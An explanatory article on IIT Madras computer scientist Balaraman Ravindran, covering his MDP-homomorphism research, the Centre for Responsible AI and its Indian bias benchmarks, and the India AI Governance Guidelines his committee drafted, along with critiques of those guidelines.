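# Balaraman Ravindran on responsible AI and India's AI governance guidelines

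## Ravindran's research and the Centre for Responsible AI

Balaraman Ravindran is an Indian computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. He heads the Department of Data Science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public engineering university in Chennai, and he founded and heads its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI). Responsible AI is work on making AI systems fair, understandable, safe and accountable to the people they affect. Ravindran also chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, according to his IIT Madras staff page, *Professor Balaraman Ravindran*. The Guidelines came out in November 2025 and are not legally binding.

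Ravindran earned his first degree at Madurai-Kamaraj University and a research master's at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. He did his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. According to FactorDaily's *Wizard of AI*, he finished in February 2004, found an opening at IIT Madras and stayed. He is the founding head of the institute's Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI, CeRAI, and the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, which now houses the other two. SeedToScale's biographical note *Balaraman Ravindran* credits him with leading the curriculum design for several of the institute's data science and AI degrees. He directs its dual degree in data science and a joint master's with the University of Birmingham, which IIT Madras planned for 30 students. He works on reinforcement learning and on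 graph data, which describes networks of linked items.

### Shrinking a decision problem

Researchers usually model a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability $P(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $R(s,a)$ is the expected payoff for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

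A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, each discounted by a factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. Solving the MDP means finding a policy whose value is the highest possible in every state at once. Those best values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big]$$

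Markov decision processes (MDPs) can become too large because each yes-or-no feature added to the description of a state doubles the number of states. Many of those states differ in ways that don't affect the decision, and Ravindran's early work was about finding and merging them. *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) extended Thomas Dean and Robert Givan's method for shrinking MDPs to problems with symmetries.

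Their tool is the MDP homomorphism, a map from a large MDP to a smaller one that keeps the large one's dynamics. It has two parts. A function $f$ sends each state $s$ to a state $f(s)$ of the small problem, and for each state a separate function $g_s$ translates the actions available there. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, state the two conditions that the map must meet:

$$P'(f(s), g_s(a), f(s')) = \sum_{s'' :\, f(s'') = f(s')} P(s,a,s'')$$

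$$R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a)$$

The first condition is that the chance of an action leading to a merged state in the small problem must equal the sum of the chances of reaching each original state inside it. The second is that the translated action must earn the same reward as the original.

A small grid illustrates the conditions. It has three columns and three rows, and cell $(x, y)$ is in column $x$ from the west and row $y$ from the south. The goal is the north-east corner, (3, 3). An agent can step north, east, south or west. Each step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. The grid has 9 states and, with four actions in each, 36 state-action pairs. Swapping $x$ with $y$, north with east, and south with west leaves the problem unchanged, because the grid is symmetric across the diagonal from south-west to north-east. So $f$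 can merge (2, 3) with (3, 2), (1, 2) with (2, 1), and (1, 3) with (3, 1). The three cells on the diagonal stay single, which leaves 6 states and 18 state-action pairs.

The centre cell, (2, 2), shows why the first condition uses a sum. A step north from the centre reaches (2, 3) with probability 1 and (3, 2) with probability 0. A step east reaches them with probabilities 0 and 1. Both sums are 1, so north and east from the centre become one action in the small problem, "move to the merged cell".

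Ravindran and Barto single out the separate translation for each state as their key innovation. In the grid, east from (2, 3) reaches the goal, while east from (3, 2) hits a wall. A method that requires the same action names everywhere therefore treats the two cells as different and cannot shrink this grid at all. Even with the translation, one mirror symmetry can at best halve the number of states. For example, it reduces a grid of 100 by 100 cells from 10,000 states to 5,050.

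Once the small problem is solved, its policy can be converted into a policy for the large one. Where several actions in the large problem correspond to one action in the small problem, the converted policy divides that action's probability equally among them, so at the centre of the grid it goes north half the time and east half the time. Ravindran and Barto had proved that if a policy is optimal for the small problem, the converted policy is optimal for the large one.

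Exact symmetry is rare outside toy problems. In their own example a step east succeeds nine times in ten and a step north only eight times in ten. An approximate homomorphism merges such pairs anyway and gives the merged action their average, here 0.85 if both count equally. The carried-back policy may then fall short of the best one, and the paper bounds the shortfall in any state by

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right)$$

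where $K_r$ is the largest error that averaging introduces in the rewards, $K_p$ the largest total error in the transition probabilities, and $\delta$ the range of rewards in the small problem. On the three-by-three grid, with south and west always succeeding, $K_r$ is 0, $K_p$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 the bound comes to 9. But no state in that problem can be worth less than −10, so a promise to lose at most 9 is barely a promise. The real loss is zero, since every shortest route uses the same number of east and north steps in some order. The bound is correct and can be very loose, and Ravindran and Barto themselves point out that the true loss may be nothing.

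A second difficulty is finding the symmetries. In *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran proved that this is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from their labels. Practical solvers for that graph problem do well on average.

Ravindran's dissertation, *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), extended the idea to options, which are multi-step routines that an agent treats as single actions, such as "walk to the door". In one test problem, an agent must collect five objects from a set of similar rooms. An ordinary agent would learn a separate routine for each room, but Ravindran's agent learns a single "relativized" routine for fetching the object and leaving, and works out which rotation or reflection fits the room it is in. This was an early form of transfer, in which an agent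 reuses what it learned on one task for another. The experiments used small simulated rooms and simple games, years before deep neural networks entered the field.

The homomorphism has lasted better than those test problems. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) brought it into neural networks, using symmetries such as the left-right symmetry of balancing a pole on a cart. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a later dissertation, calls the guarantee for approximate homomorphisms one of the strongest results of its kind. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) and *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns how much data symmetric problems need, still build on the definition. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) sets a looser standard for a sound simplification and proves that every MDP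 homomorphism meets it, as do some simplifications that are not homomorphisms.

### The Centre for Responsible AI

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for electronics and information technology, inaugurated CeRAI on 27 April 2023. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, describes it as a "virtual" centre that the Robert Bosch Centre launched. Google gave 1 million US dollars and became the first "platinum" member of CeRAI's consortium, according to IIT Madras (2023). The telecoms company Ericsson (2023) joined at the same level that September for five years. The Wadhwani School, to which CeRAI now formally belongs, received a much larger sum in January 2024, an endowment of 110 crore (1.1 billion) rupees from the IIT Madras alumnus Sunil Wadhwani, according to Financial Express' *IIT Madras receives endowment of Rs 110 crore from Sunil Wadhwani* (2024).

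In *The next (r)evolution. Managing human-allied Artificial Intelligence*, Ravindran (2023) lists industry, government, legal experts, social scientists, industry bodies and other universities among the consortium's participants. At the launch, CeRAI was already working with the software industry association NASSCOM on training material and toolkits, and with the legal think tank Vidhi on ways for affected people to take part in decisions about AI.

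CeRAI aims to become "the standard body in the country" for recommending guidelines and policies on accountable AI, according to its *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*. Its funding is relevant to that aim because two of its sponsors, Google and Ericsson, build or deploy the systems that such guidelines would cover. CeRAI's *Governing-Council* lists Kaushik Dey, whom Ericsson's announcement describes as a research leader at Ericsson Research in India. Ravindran has personally received faculty awards from Google, Amazon Research, Intel and others, as IIT Madras' *Complete Profile* records. Such ties are common in engineering departments and do not discredit a finding, but they matter when a centre advises a government on rules for its own sponsors.

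Ravindran divides the centre's work into three themes: making AI understandable, AI and safety, and AI and society. For the first, he wants a system to explain itself in the form its field already accepts, so that a doctor gets the kind of reasons doctors give. The projects in CeRAI's *Making-Ai-Understandable* include assessments of endoscopy procedures, legal judgment prediction and the inner workings of attention networks. Other projects there concern reinforcement learning, his original field, and aim to explain it through cause and effect or make it safer by keeping a human in the loop.

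Ravindran asks for safety regulations that require performance guarantees in each field of use, and for insurance against unforeseeable failures. He gives the example of a medical scanner that is right 93 times out of 100, and asks whether it will miss the illness in 7 patients. Such a scanner could miss every case. If 7 of every 100 people scanned are ill, a scanner that declares everyone healthy is still right 93 times out of 100.

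The third theme starts from his view that India "has her own dimensions of discrimination" and cannot simply adopt Western lists of what to test for. He argues that prejudice against particular castes or regions will show up in systems that learn from Indian data, and that engineers need social scientists to recognise it. Kumar, in *Responsible Computing*, summarises a talk in which Ravindran added religion and language to caste and region. One CeRAI project draws on town planning and forest rights for procedures that would let people object to an AI system before and after its launch.

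### Measuring bias in an Indian setting

Two studies that Ravindran co-authored try to measure Indian prejudices in AI systems. In the earlier one, *InSaAF*, Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues (2024) gave language models a section of the Indian Penal Code and a one-line situation, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the section applied. They used 15 sections and about 100 situations, a quarter of them innocent acts such as planting a tree. They also varied the person in each situation, using 32 regional identities, 7 castes, 6 religions and 2 genders, which produced about 74,000 prompts.

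Their fairness score is the share of cases in which a model gives the same answer for every identity of a given type. They combine it with the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that falls when a model misses the rare "yes" cases, into a single "legal safety score" between 0 and 1. LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, would have scored highly on fairness alone, because before any extra training it answered "no" to practically everything and so treated all groups alike. It was also right about 93% of the time, since only about 7% of the cases called for a "yes". But it missed nearly all of those cases, so its legal safety score was close to zero, below that of the older LLaMA.

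Further training on prompts of the same kind raised the score for both models, and hiding the person's identity during that training worked about as well as showing it. The gain is limited because the test prompts were generated in the same way as the training prompts, and Tripathi and colleagues caution that real legal decisions involve far more than a yes or no on one statute. The fairness score is also stricter for some groups than for others. A model must give 32 matching answers to pass on region but only two to pass on gender, so the two results are not comparable.

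*IndiCASA* (Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues, 2025) moves from yes-or-no questions to free text. Its dataset has 2,575 English sentences on caste, religion, gender, disability and socioeconomic status; 1,390 express a stereotype and 1,185 reverse one. Language models drafted variations on sentences from an older Indian dataset, IndiBias. Language experts then cleaned them up, and social scientists removed those that had no clear stereotype or got the culture wrong.

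The researchers used these sentences to train an encoder, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, to place stereotypes close together and far from their opposites. Off-the-shelf encoders do this poorly. They produce nearly identical lists for "the Dalit family lived in a luxurious mansion" and the same sentence about a Brahmin family, though an Indian reader would find the two statements very different. Each language model then filled in the blank in sentences from IndiBias, and the encoder sorted the completions into stereotypes and their opposites. If $p$ is the share of stereotypes, the bias score is $200 \times |p - 0.5|$. It is 0 for an even split and 100 if the completions are all stereotypes or all opposites.

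| Model | Caste | Religion | Disability | Gender | Socioeconomic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.3 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.4 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 3.8 | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.2 | 8.6 | 33.3 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7 | 1.2 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.0 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 37.1 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
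| Phi-3.5-mini | 24.4 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-8B | 25.0 | 6.3 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 28.3 | 24.3 |

All seven models produced more stereotypes than reversals overall. Size did not predict the score. The best and third-best models each have about 1 billion parameters, but Phi-3.5-mini, which is also small, ranked near the bottom. Results were mixed for Google, the centre's founding sponsor, whose two Gemma models came first and fifth.

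Santhosh G S and colleagues draw two main conclusions about the categories, and both need some care. One is that disability bias is the most persistent, and disability does have the highest score for five of the seven models. But nearly all the proportions behind the disability scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each model completed only about 24 disability sentences, compared with roughly 200 on gender. On 24 sentences, a model with no preference would score 16.7 or higher more than half the time. Phi's score of 50.0 is harder to attribute to chance, because such a model would get a score that extreme only about once in 44 tries. All seven models lean the same way on disability, which is some further evidence of bias, though they all completed the same sentences.

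The study's other conclusion is that religious bias is low, probably because developers everywhere pay attention to religion. But the low score may also reflect encoder error. The trained encoder was worst at telling stereotypes from their opposites in the religion category, and an encoder that classifies at random will split completions about evenly, which the formula scores as no bias. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The paper also reports Phi's disability score inconsistently, as 35.1 in the discussion and 50.0 in the results table.

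The study establishes a way to test for caste and other Indian stereotypes without access to a model's internals, so the test could in principle run on commercial systems too. The seven models tested were small ones from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. CeRAI has since continued to focus on measurement, which was the theme of the industry conclave it held on 22 October 2026.

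### Advisory posts

Ravindran has sat on government and international panels for much of the time he has run these centres. CeRAI's *Advisory Activities* gives dates for only some of them:

- 2023: the Netherlands launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, on which he is a commissioner for Asia.
- November 2023: India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up the sub-committee on AI governance guidelines, with Ravindran as chairman.
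- 2024: he advised Shakti, a group of fact-checkers and news publishers that tracked misinformation and deepfakes around the Indian general election.
- Undated: he is a member of the Reserve Bank of India's committee on responsible and ethical AI in finance, known as FREE-AI, and of a MeitY committee on deepfakes. He also chaired a national task force on cybersecurity and AI.

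## What the India AI Governance Guidelines recommend

Two committees, both headed by Ravindran, worked on the Guidelines over about two years. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. The business group USISPF (2025) dates the advisory group to 9 November 2023, but the research organisation Centre for Internet & Society gives that date for the drafting subcommittee. The annex to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) gives only the year.

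MeitY published the subcommittee's report for comment in early January 2025. The ministry first set a deadline of 27 January, according to Storyboard18, and later extended it to 27 February, according to IndiaAI. It received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. In July 2025 MeitY formed a new drafting committee to review them. Five of its eleven members worked for MeitY, its IndiaAI Mission or the telecoms department. The Guidelines list another member, Kalika Bali, as an adviser to IndiaAI, while the official announcement, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), lists Bali as a researcher at Microsoft Research India. The government released the final text on 5 November 2025.

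The press report *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes the guidelines as a "significantly changed revision" of the January report, but much of the substance carried over. In both texts, the drafters preferred existing laws to new ones, asked for coordination across government and proposed a database to which people could report incidents without being punished. The table shows the main differences, relying on accounts of the January report from the Centre for Internet & Society, USISPF and Storyboard18.

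| Subject | January 2025 report | November 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Eight, partly inspired by those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Seven sutras, adapted from a Reserve Bank of India report |
| Coordination | A permanent inter-ministerial committee, with a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY | An AI Governance Group, with an expert committee and the AI Safety Institute to advise it |
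| Incident database | The Technical Secretariat runs it | A national database draws on local ones; no operator named |
| Legal reform | A sub-group suggests measures for a proposed Digital India Act | Targeted amendments to existing laws |
| Copyright | Exceptions for AI training are "extremely narrow"; rights holders may need guardrails | Support for letting developers mine text and data, with protection for rights holders |

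Of the changes, the one to copyright helps AI developers most directly. But the July committee left the matter unsettled because another government committee was already studying it.

### The sutras and pillars

The committee took its principles from the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee, on which Ravindran also sat. That body published seven sutras for AI in finance in August 2025, and the July committee adapted them for every sector:

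- **Trust is the Foundation:** without trust, people will not adopt AI widely enough to benefit from it.
- **People First:** humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- **Innovation over Restraint:** governance should encourage responsible innovation.
- **Fairness and Equity:** developers should test systems for discrimination, including against marginalised communities.
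- **Accountability:** responsibility should depend on an actor's function, the risk of harm and the care expected.
- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should get clear explanations, as far as the technology permits.
- **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems should detect anomalies and give early warnings, and developers should use resources sparingly.

The sutra "Innovation over Restraint" is weaker than its name suggests. The committee wrote, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this is a tie-breaker: when two policies protect people equally well, a regulator should choose the one that leaves more room for innovation. The sutra does not settle the choice when one policy protects people better, and it favours only "responsible" innovation.

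In many cases nobody will know whether other things are equal. The committee did not say who must show that they are, and it wanted an incident database because India needs better data on AI harms. Its advice to regulators leans towards allowing a system when evidence is limited. The committee said regulators should prioritise "real and present harm" and threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and avoid licences and mandatory approvals "unless deemed necessary".

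Official summaries have stressed different sides of this. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), published in February, gives the sutra's full wording but leaves the condition out of its "key takeaways". Two months earlier, Press Information Bureau (2025) emphasised that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But the Guidelines have no legal force, so any actual restriction has to come from a law or a regulator.

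The committee grouped its recommendations under six pillars: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. The first two are more about adoption than control. They build on the IndiaAI Mission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the Mission's budget at about 10,372 crore (104 billion) rupees. By August 2025 the Mission was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, at subsidised rates. The committee also wanted tax rebates and loans to help small firms adopt AI, and training for police and civil servants. It also treated access to computing power and data as a safety matter, since developers need both to test whether a system is fair to Indians.

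### From existing law to circuit breakers

The committee concluded that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage". In its view, existing laws cover many harms. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, and the data protection act covers a company that trains a model on personal data without consent. The European Union, by contrast, has an AI Act that categorises systems by risk.

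An annex to the Guidelines matches other harms to statutes. For discrimination by hiring software, it lists laws on disability, transgender people, wages, and Scheduled Castes and Tribes. These are only examples, but none deals with the regional prejudice that Ravindran warns about.

The committee wanted targeted amendments where the law has gaps. Its main example is the Information Technology Act of 2000, which defines an "intermediary" so broadly that the term covers telecoms companies, search engines and cyber cafes. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for other people's unlawful content if they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify it. A chatbot writes its own answers, so the committee thought this protection would probably not extend to many generative systems. It asked for an amendment to clarify how the law classifies such systems and who is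 liable for them.

The government has since made rules in both areas. It issued rules under the data protection act on 13 November 2025, to take effect in phases until 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In 2026 it amended the rules for online intermediaries to cover deepfakes and speed up takedowns, according to the Press Information Bureau's February summary.

In its white paper on AI governance, the Principal Scientific Adviser's own office warns that existing provisions on impersonation, obscenity and defamation usually apply only after harm has occurred, according to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*. This is a weakness of relying on existing law, because by then a biased model may already be in wide use and hard to correct.

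The committee divided the risks of AI into six categories:

- malicious use, such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of training data
- bias and discrimination
- transparency failures, such as using personal data without consent
- systemic risks, such as disruption from market concentration or geopolitical instability
- loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety
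- threats to national security, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

These categories group harms by kind, not severity. Risk-based governance also needs a way to rank uses by how dangerous they are, which the committee left to a future Indian risk classification. It mentioned high-risk uses in health and finance but did not define "high-risk".

In the meantime, the guidelines rely on voluntary measures. Low-risk systems may need only transparency reports and a way to complain, while riskier ones may need additional safeguards. The committee suggested rewarding adoption with government certification, technical help, venture capital, and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials with some legal immunity. Some voluntary measures could later become mandatory "as the industry matures", with regulators enforcing them, but the committee gave no test for maturity. It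 suggested that MeitY publish a compliance schedule "in the next 9-12 months", a period that ended in November 2026.

The techno-legal approach builds legal requirements into the design of a system. The committee's example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which India first used in finance. DEPA shares data according to permissions recorded in "consent tokens". Applied to AI training, it would make the use of personal data easier to audit. The committee acknowledged that privacy-protecting techniques can make a model perform worse, and that controls on training data do little about how people use the finished model. It therefore also asked for audits, transparency rules and sector-specific regulation. It was similarly cautious about watermarks and other tools for tracing AI-generated content, because malicious users can get around them and they may threaten privacy.

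The committee recommended graded liability, under which responsibility for harm would depend on what an actor did, how much risk it could foresee and how much care it took. A company that tested its system thoroughly would owe less than one that did not, even if both systems caused the same injury. The committee gave no formula for dividing responsibility between a developer and the business that deploys its model. It noted the FREE-AI committee's call for tolerance of "first time/one-off aberrations" in finance, but left enforcement to each regulator and insisted that the rule of law is paramount.

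To prevent loss of control, the committee wanted people to be able to review or override an AI system at critical decision points. In high-speed trading a human cannot react in time, so it recommended circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in limits instead. Critical sectors would also need regular testing and audit trails. The recommendation on this point uses the word "require", so the committee meant some safeguards to be mandatory.

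### The incident database

The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to provide the evidence that a risk classification needs. The database would be federated, with regulators and other authorised bodies keeping their own databases in a standard format and the national system collecting data from them. Companies, public bodies and individuals could all report incidents. The system would protect confidentiality and operate without the threat of penalties, so that organisations have less reason to hide their failures. Analysts would look for patterns in the reports to help policymakers decide which uses of AI need stricter rules.

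The Reserve Bank's FREE-AI report (RBI 2025) includes a sample form that suggests what a local record might contain. A bank filling it in would report what the system was for, which model it used, whether an outside vendor was involved, what happened, who was affected, how serious the impact was and how the bank responded. If every regulator used compatible forms, an analyst could check whether the same model had failed in both a bank and a hospital.

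Even complete reports would not measure risk on their own, because a database of incidents does not record how often people use a system. A hundred incidents among a million uses are less alarming than fifty among a thousand. An industry that reports conscientiously will also look worse than one that does not.

In its main text, the committee adopted the OECD's definition, under which an incident must lead to harm, but its glossary also includes malfunctions that could cause harm. Near misses would therefore count only under the glossary's definition. The committee also did not say whether regulators could use a company's confidential report against it in an enforcement case. If regulators could, the promise of no penalty for reporting would give companies little protection.

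Ravindran's own proposal was stricter than the committee's. In *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, published a month before the Guidelines, Raju and Ravindran (2025) also recommended a federated database, but under an independent ombudsman. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems, and for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. Regulators would identify who was liable, which could lead to fines or withdrawal of the system. They also proposed a public register of the AI systems that the government uses. The Guidelines cite this work as forthcoming, so the committee knew of it, but chose confidential reporting without penalties. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press also wants mandatory reporting, with public access to the results.

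Avinash Agarwal, a telecoms official who served on the July committee, has since worked on the missing details. In *A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2026) propose a common national standard that would let each sector collect its own data while analysts compare results across sectors. They say that the practical mechanisms for such a system are still undefined and that there is a risk of under-reporting in power and telecoms.

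### A worked example: radiology and foetal sex

AI models that analyse radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus and so make unlawful sex selection easier. The committee identified this as a gap in the law and asked for a review of the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act. It did not develop the example further, but its other recommendations would apply together roughly as follows.

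The review would have to establish whether an Act written for clinics and scanners also binds a software company whose model has a different medical purpose. If it does not, the committee's remedy would be to amend the Act. The misuse falls under malicious use, one of the committee's six categories, because the harm comes from what somebody does with the software, even if it works perfectly.

The committee treats health as a sensitive sector, so the developer would probably need to do more than publish a transparency report. The developer could test whether the model can infer sex from a scan, even if nobody trained it to, and ask an outside auditor to check the result. A techno-legal safeguard would make the software withhold that information and log every scan. This would stop an ordinary user from learning the sex, but not someone who trains a separate model to infer it.

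Under graded liability, a developer that foresaw the misuse and blocked it would bear little responsibility, and a clinic that deliberately bypassed the block would bear much more. A developer that never tested for the problem could not claim to have taken the same care.

Human oversight helps less here than usual because the person supervising the software may be the one breaking the law. A log that the clinic cannot alter would be more useful. Clinics and families that took part in an illegal test also have little reason to report it to the incident database, and a promise of no penalties could hardly cover the crime itself. A risk classification based mainly on reports would therefore rank this misuse too low. Regulators would need other evidence, such as inspections or the sex ratio at birth.

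### The institutions, and progress by late 2026

A case like this one involves health law, IT law and policing. To coordinate such work, the committee proposed an AI Governance Group, a small permanent body under the Principal Scientific Adviser that would set policy across ministries and study gaps in the law. The group may not be that small, since its suggested membership already includes 14 institutions. Among them is the Indian Council of Medical Research, but not the health ministry. MeitY would appoint a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to brief the group on new AI capabilities, risks and foreign policy. The experts would come from fields such as machine learning, law, public administration and national security.

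The AI Safety Institute would do the technical work, acting as a hub with outside partners. The committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, advise companies and represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes. It would have no power to punish, because enforcement would stay with the sectoral regulators. In the radiology case, for instance, the institute could design a test for whether a model reveals foetal sex, but health authorities would have to act on the result.

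Progress has been uneven. The institute dates from January 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, before the committee asked for it to have adequate resources. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau repeated that request and still listed the governance group, the expert committee and the incident database as things to be done. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* listed the new institutions together as "proposed / constituted" and the database as "proposed", and noted that India had no AI regulator. The committee had placed the groundwork for the database in the short term and its operation in the medium term, but gave no dates for either.

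## The case for regulating harmful uses, and its critics

The Guidelines depend on the argument that India should spread AI quickly, restrict the uses that hurt people, and write new laws once it knows where the harm is. Ravindran has defended parts of this argument. Other parts come only from the committee or officials, and on some points he has asked for stricter rules than they have.

### The argument and who makes it

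The case for regulating harmful uses starts from the premise that India has a great deal to gain from wide use of AI. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a podcast interview for the think tank Carnegie India (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Ravindran himself said that AI could improve basic health care, education and government services across the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He wants these countries to care as much about "enablement", such as computing power and training, as about regulation.

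Adoption so far has been uneven. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Nadkarni cites an OpenAI report that about half of India's ChatGPT users are in ten cities that together have less than 10% of its population. Light rules alone will not correct this imbalance, so this part of the argument depends as much on the subsidies and training in the Guidelines as on regulatory restraint.

Ravindran also says that regulation should not stifle adoption. Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission and sat on the drafting committee, said in October 2025 that regulation at this stage might favour big technology companies over Indian ones, according to PTI's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI*. This is plausible, since a 5 million rupee audit would take up a tenth of the revenue of a start-up earning 50 million rupees, but a negligible share of Google's.

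But neither man offers a measurement. The closest thing to an Indian trial came in March 2024, when the government told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models. The order "jolted the industry", according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), and the government replaced it after sharp criticism. The episode shows how strongly companies disliked one heavy rule, but it is little evidence about the effect of lighter ones. The committee's first sutra implies that rules that increase trust could speed up adoption.

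According to the January 2025 report from the earlier subcommittee, which Ravindran also chaired, harm depends on where and how people use a system. His 2023 article implies the same, since he asked for performance guarantees in each field of use. In the podcast he also rejected a universal AI policy because countries and cultures differ too much, but he was talking about rules for the whole world. He has, however, asked for a legal performance guarantee for medical scanners, which would be a prescriptive rule.

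The committee and officials claim that existing law already covers much of the harm. The committee tied this claim to "the current assessment of risks", so its position could change later. Abhishek Singh said that under this approach, the Indian Council of Medical Research would be the main regulator of AI in health care, and the Reserve Bank would regulate AI in finance.

General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme poorly. *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* (Malhotra, 2025) describes a 14-year-old in New Delhi whose anxiety attack ChatGPT reportedly mistook for a gastric infection. ChatGPT is not sold as a medical device, and it is unclear which regulator should act. The January report had warned that high-risk uses may arise outside the tightly regulated sectors.

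Ravindran's most distinctive argument is that governments should gather data before they make policy. He says, for example, that a government cannot judge how jobs will change until it knows which sectors use AI and for what, so he values companies' promises to publish usage data. He gives a similar reason for self-regulation and incident reporting. The tools for building legal rules into AI systems are not ready, and in the meantime reports can "surface what is happening on the ground".

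This works best for harms that are frequent and visible. In a study of gig workers from Ravindran's own centre, algorithms assign the work and rate performance, but the workers believe a human makes these decisions, according to IIT Madras (2025). A worker who does not know that software cut their hours will not report it as an AI incident.

### How this differs from the EU's AI Act

The European Union also regulates by risk, but it fixes the risk classes and duties in advance. Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues list the four classes as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable in *Comments Submitted on the ‘Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development’*. High-risk uses include critical infrastructure, biometrics, education, health care, workplace management and finance, and they carry duties on transparency, data governance and human oversight.

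The EU's scheme classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because of its purpose, even if no one has complained about it. In India, a company could launch the same software under voluntary measures. If it discriminated, a rejected applicant could turn to existing laws on disability or wages, and a pattern of incident reports might lead to stricter rules. The EU's approach can prevent the first harm but burdens some harmless products. India's avoids that burden, but some people will be hurt before the rules tighten.

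An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The delay supports the Indian committee's caution about detailed duties for a fast-moving technology. It is weaker evidence against risk classes themselves, because the EU kept them.

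Fixed classes can also help innovators, because a start-up with a harmless product would at least know that the law considered it harmless. Commenting on the January 2025 draft, Dadhich and colleagues argued that without such classes a single standard would be too lenient for biometric surveillance and too strict for a recommendation engine. The November text promised an Indian risk classification but did not supply one, so their objection still applies.

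### Two hard cases: facial recognition and deepfakes

In an interview with Nair (2023), *How could AI be regulated without hobbling innovation?*, Ravindran opposed facial recognition in policing because the consequences of failure are too serious. The harm an error causes depends on how the technology is used. A phone's owner can type a passcode if the phone fails to recognise them, but an innocent person may go to jail if a police system picks the wrong face.

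A low error rate does not remove the problem. Suppose a system wrongly matches only one innocent face in 100,000. If police compare a single camera image with 10 million photographs, they should expect about 100 false matches and at most one correct one, so without other evidence, any given match is very likely to be wrong.

The rest of the argument for waiting is weak when applied to police use of facial recognition. India's home minister told parliament in March 2020 that Delhi Police had used the technology to identify nearly 2,000 people as instigators of violence. The Caravan's *Dangers of facial recognition technology in Indian policing* reports that this led to 137 arrests over the next year, when no legal framework regulated the tool. Sector regulators are also little help, because in policing the state would be both the user and the regulator, whereas the Reserve Bank is separate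 from the banks it supervises.

The EU bans most real-time facial recognition by police in public places. The Indian committee did nothing comparable, and Sinha (2025) complains in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* that it gave facial recognition in public services "a wide berth". Ravindran's 2023 position is therefore stricter than the document he later approved as chairman.

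The committee called for immediate action on deepfakes, without waiting for an incident database, because the harm was already plain. Malhotra cites a 19-year-old student in Faridabad who died by suicide after allegedly being blackmailed with deepfake images.

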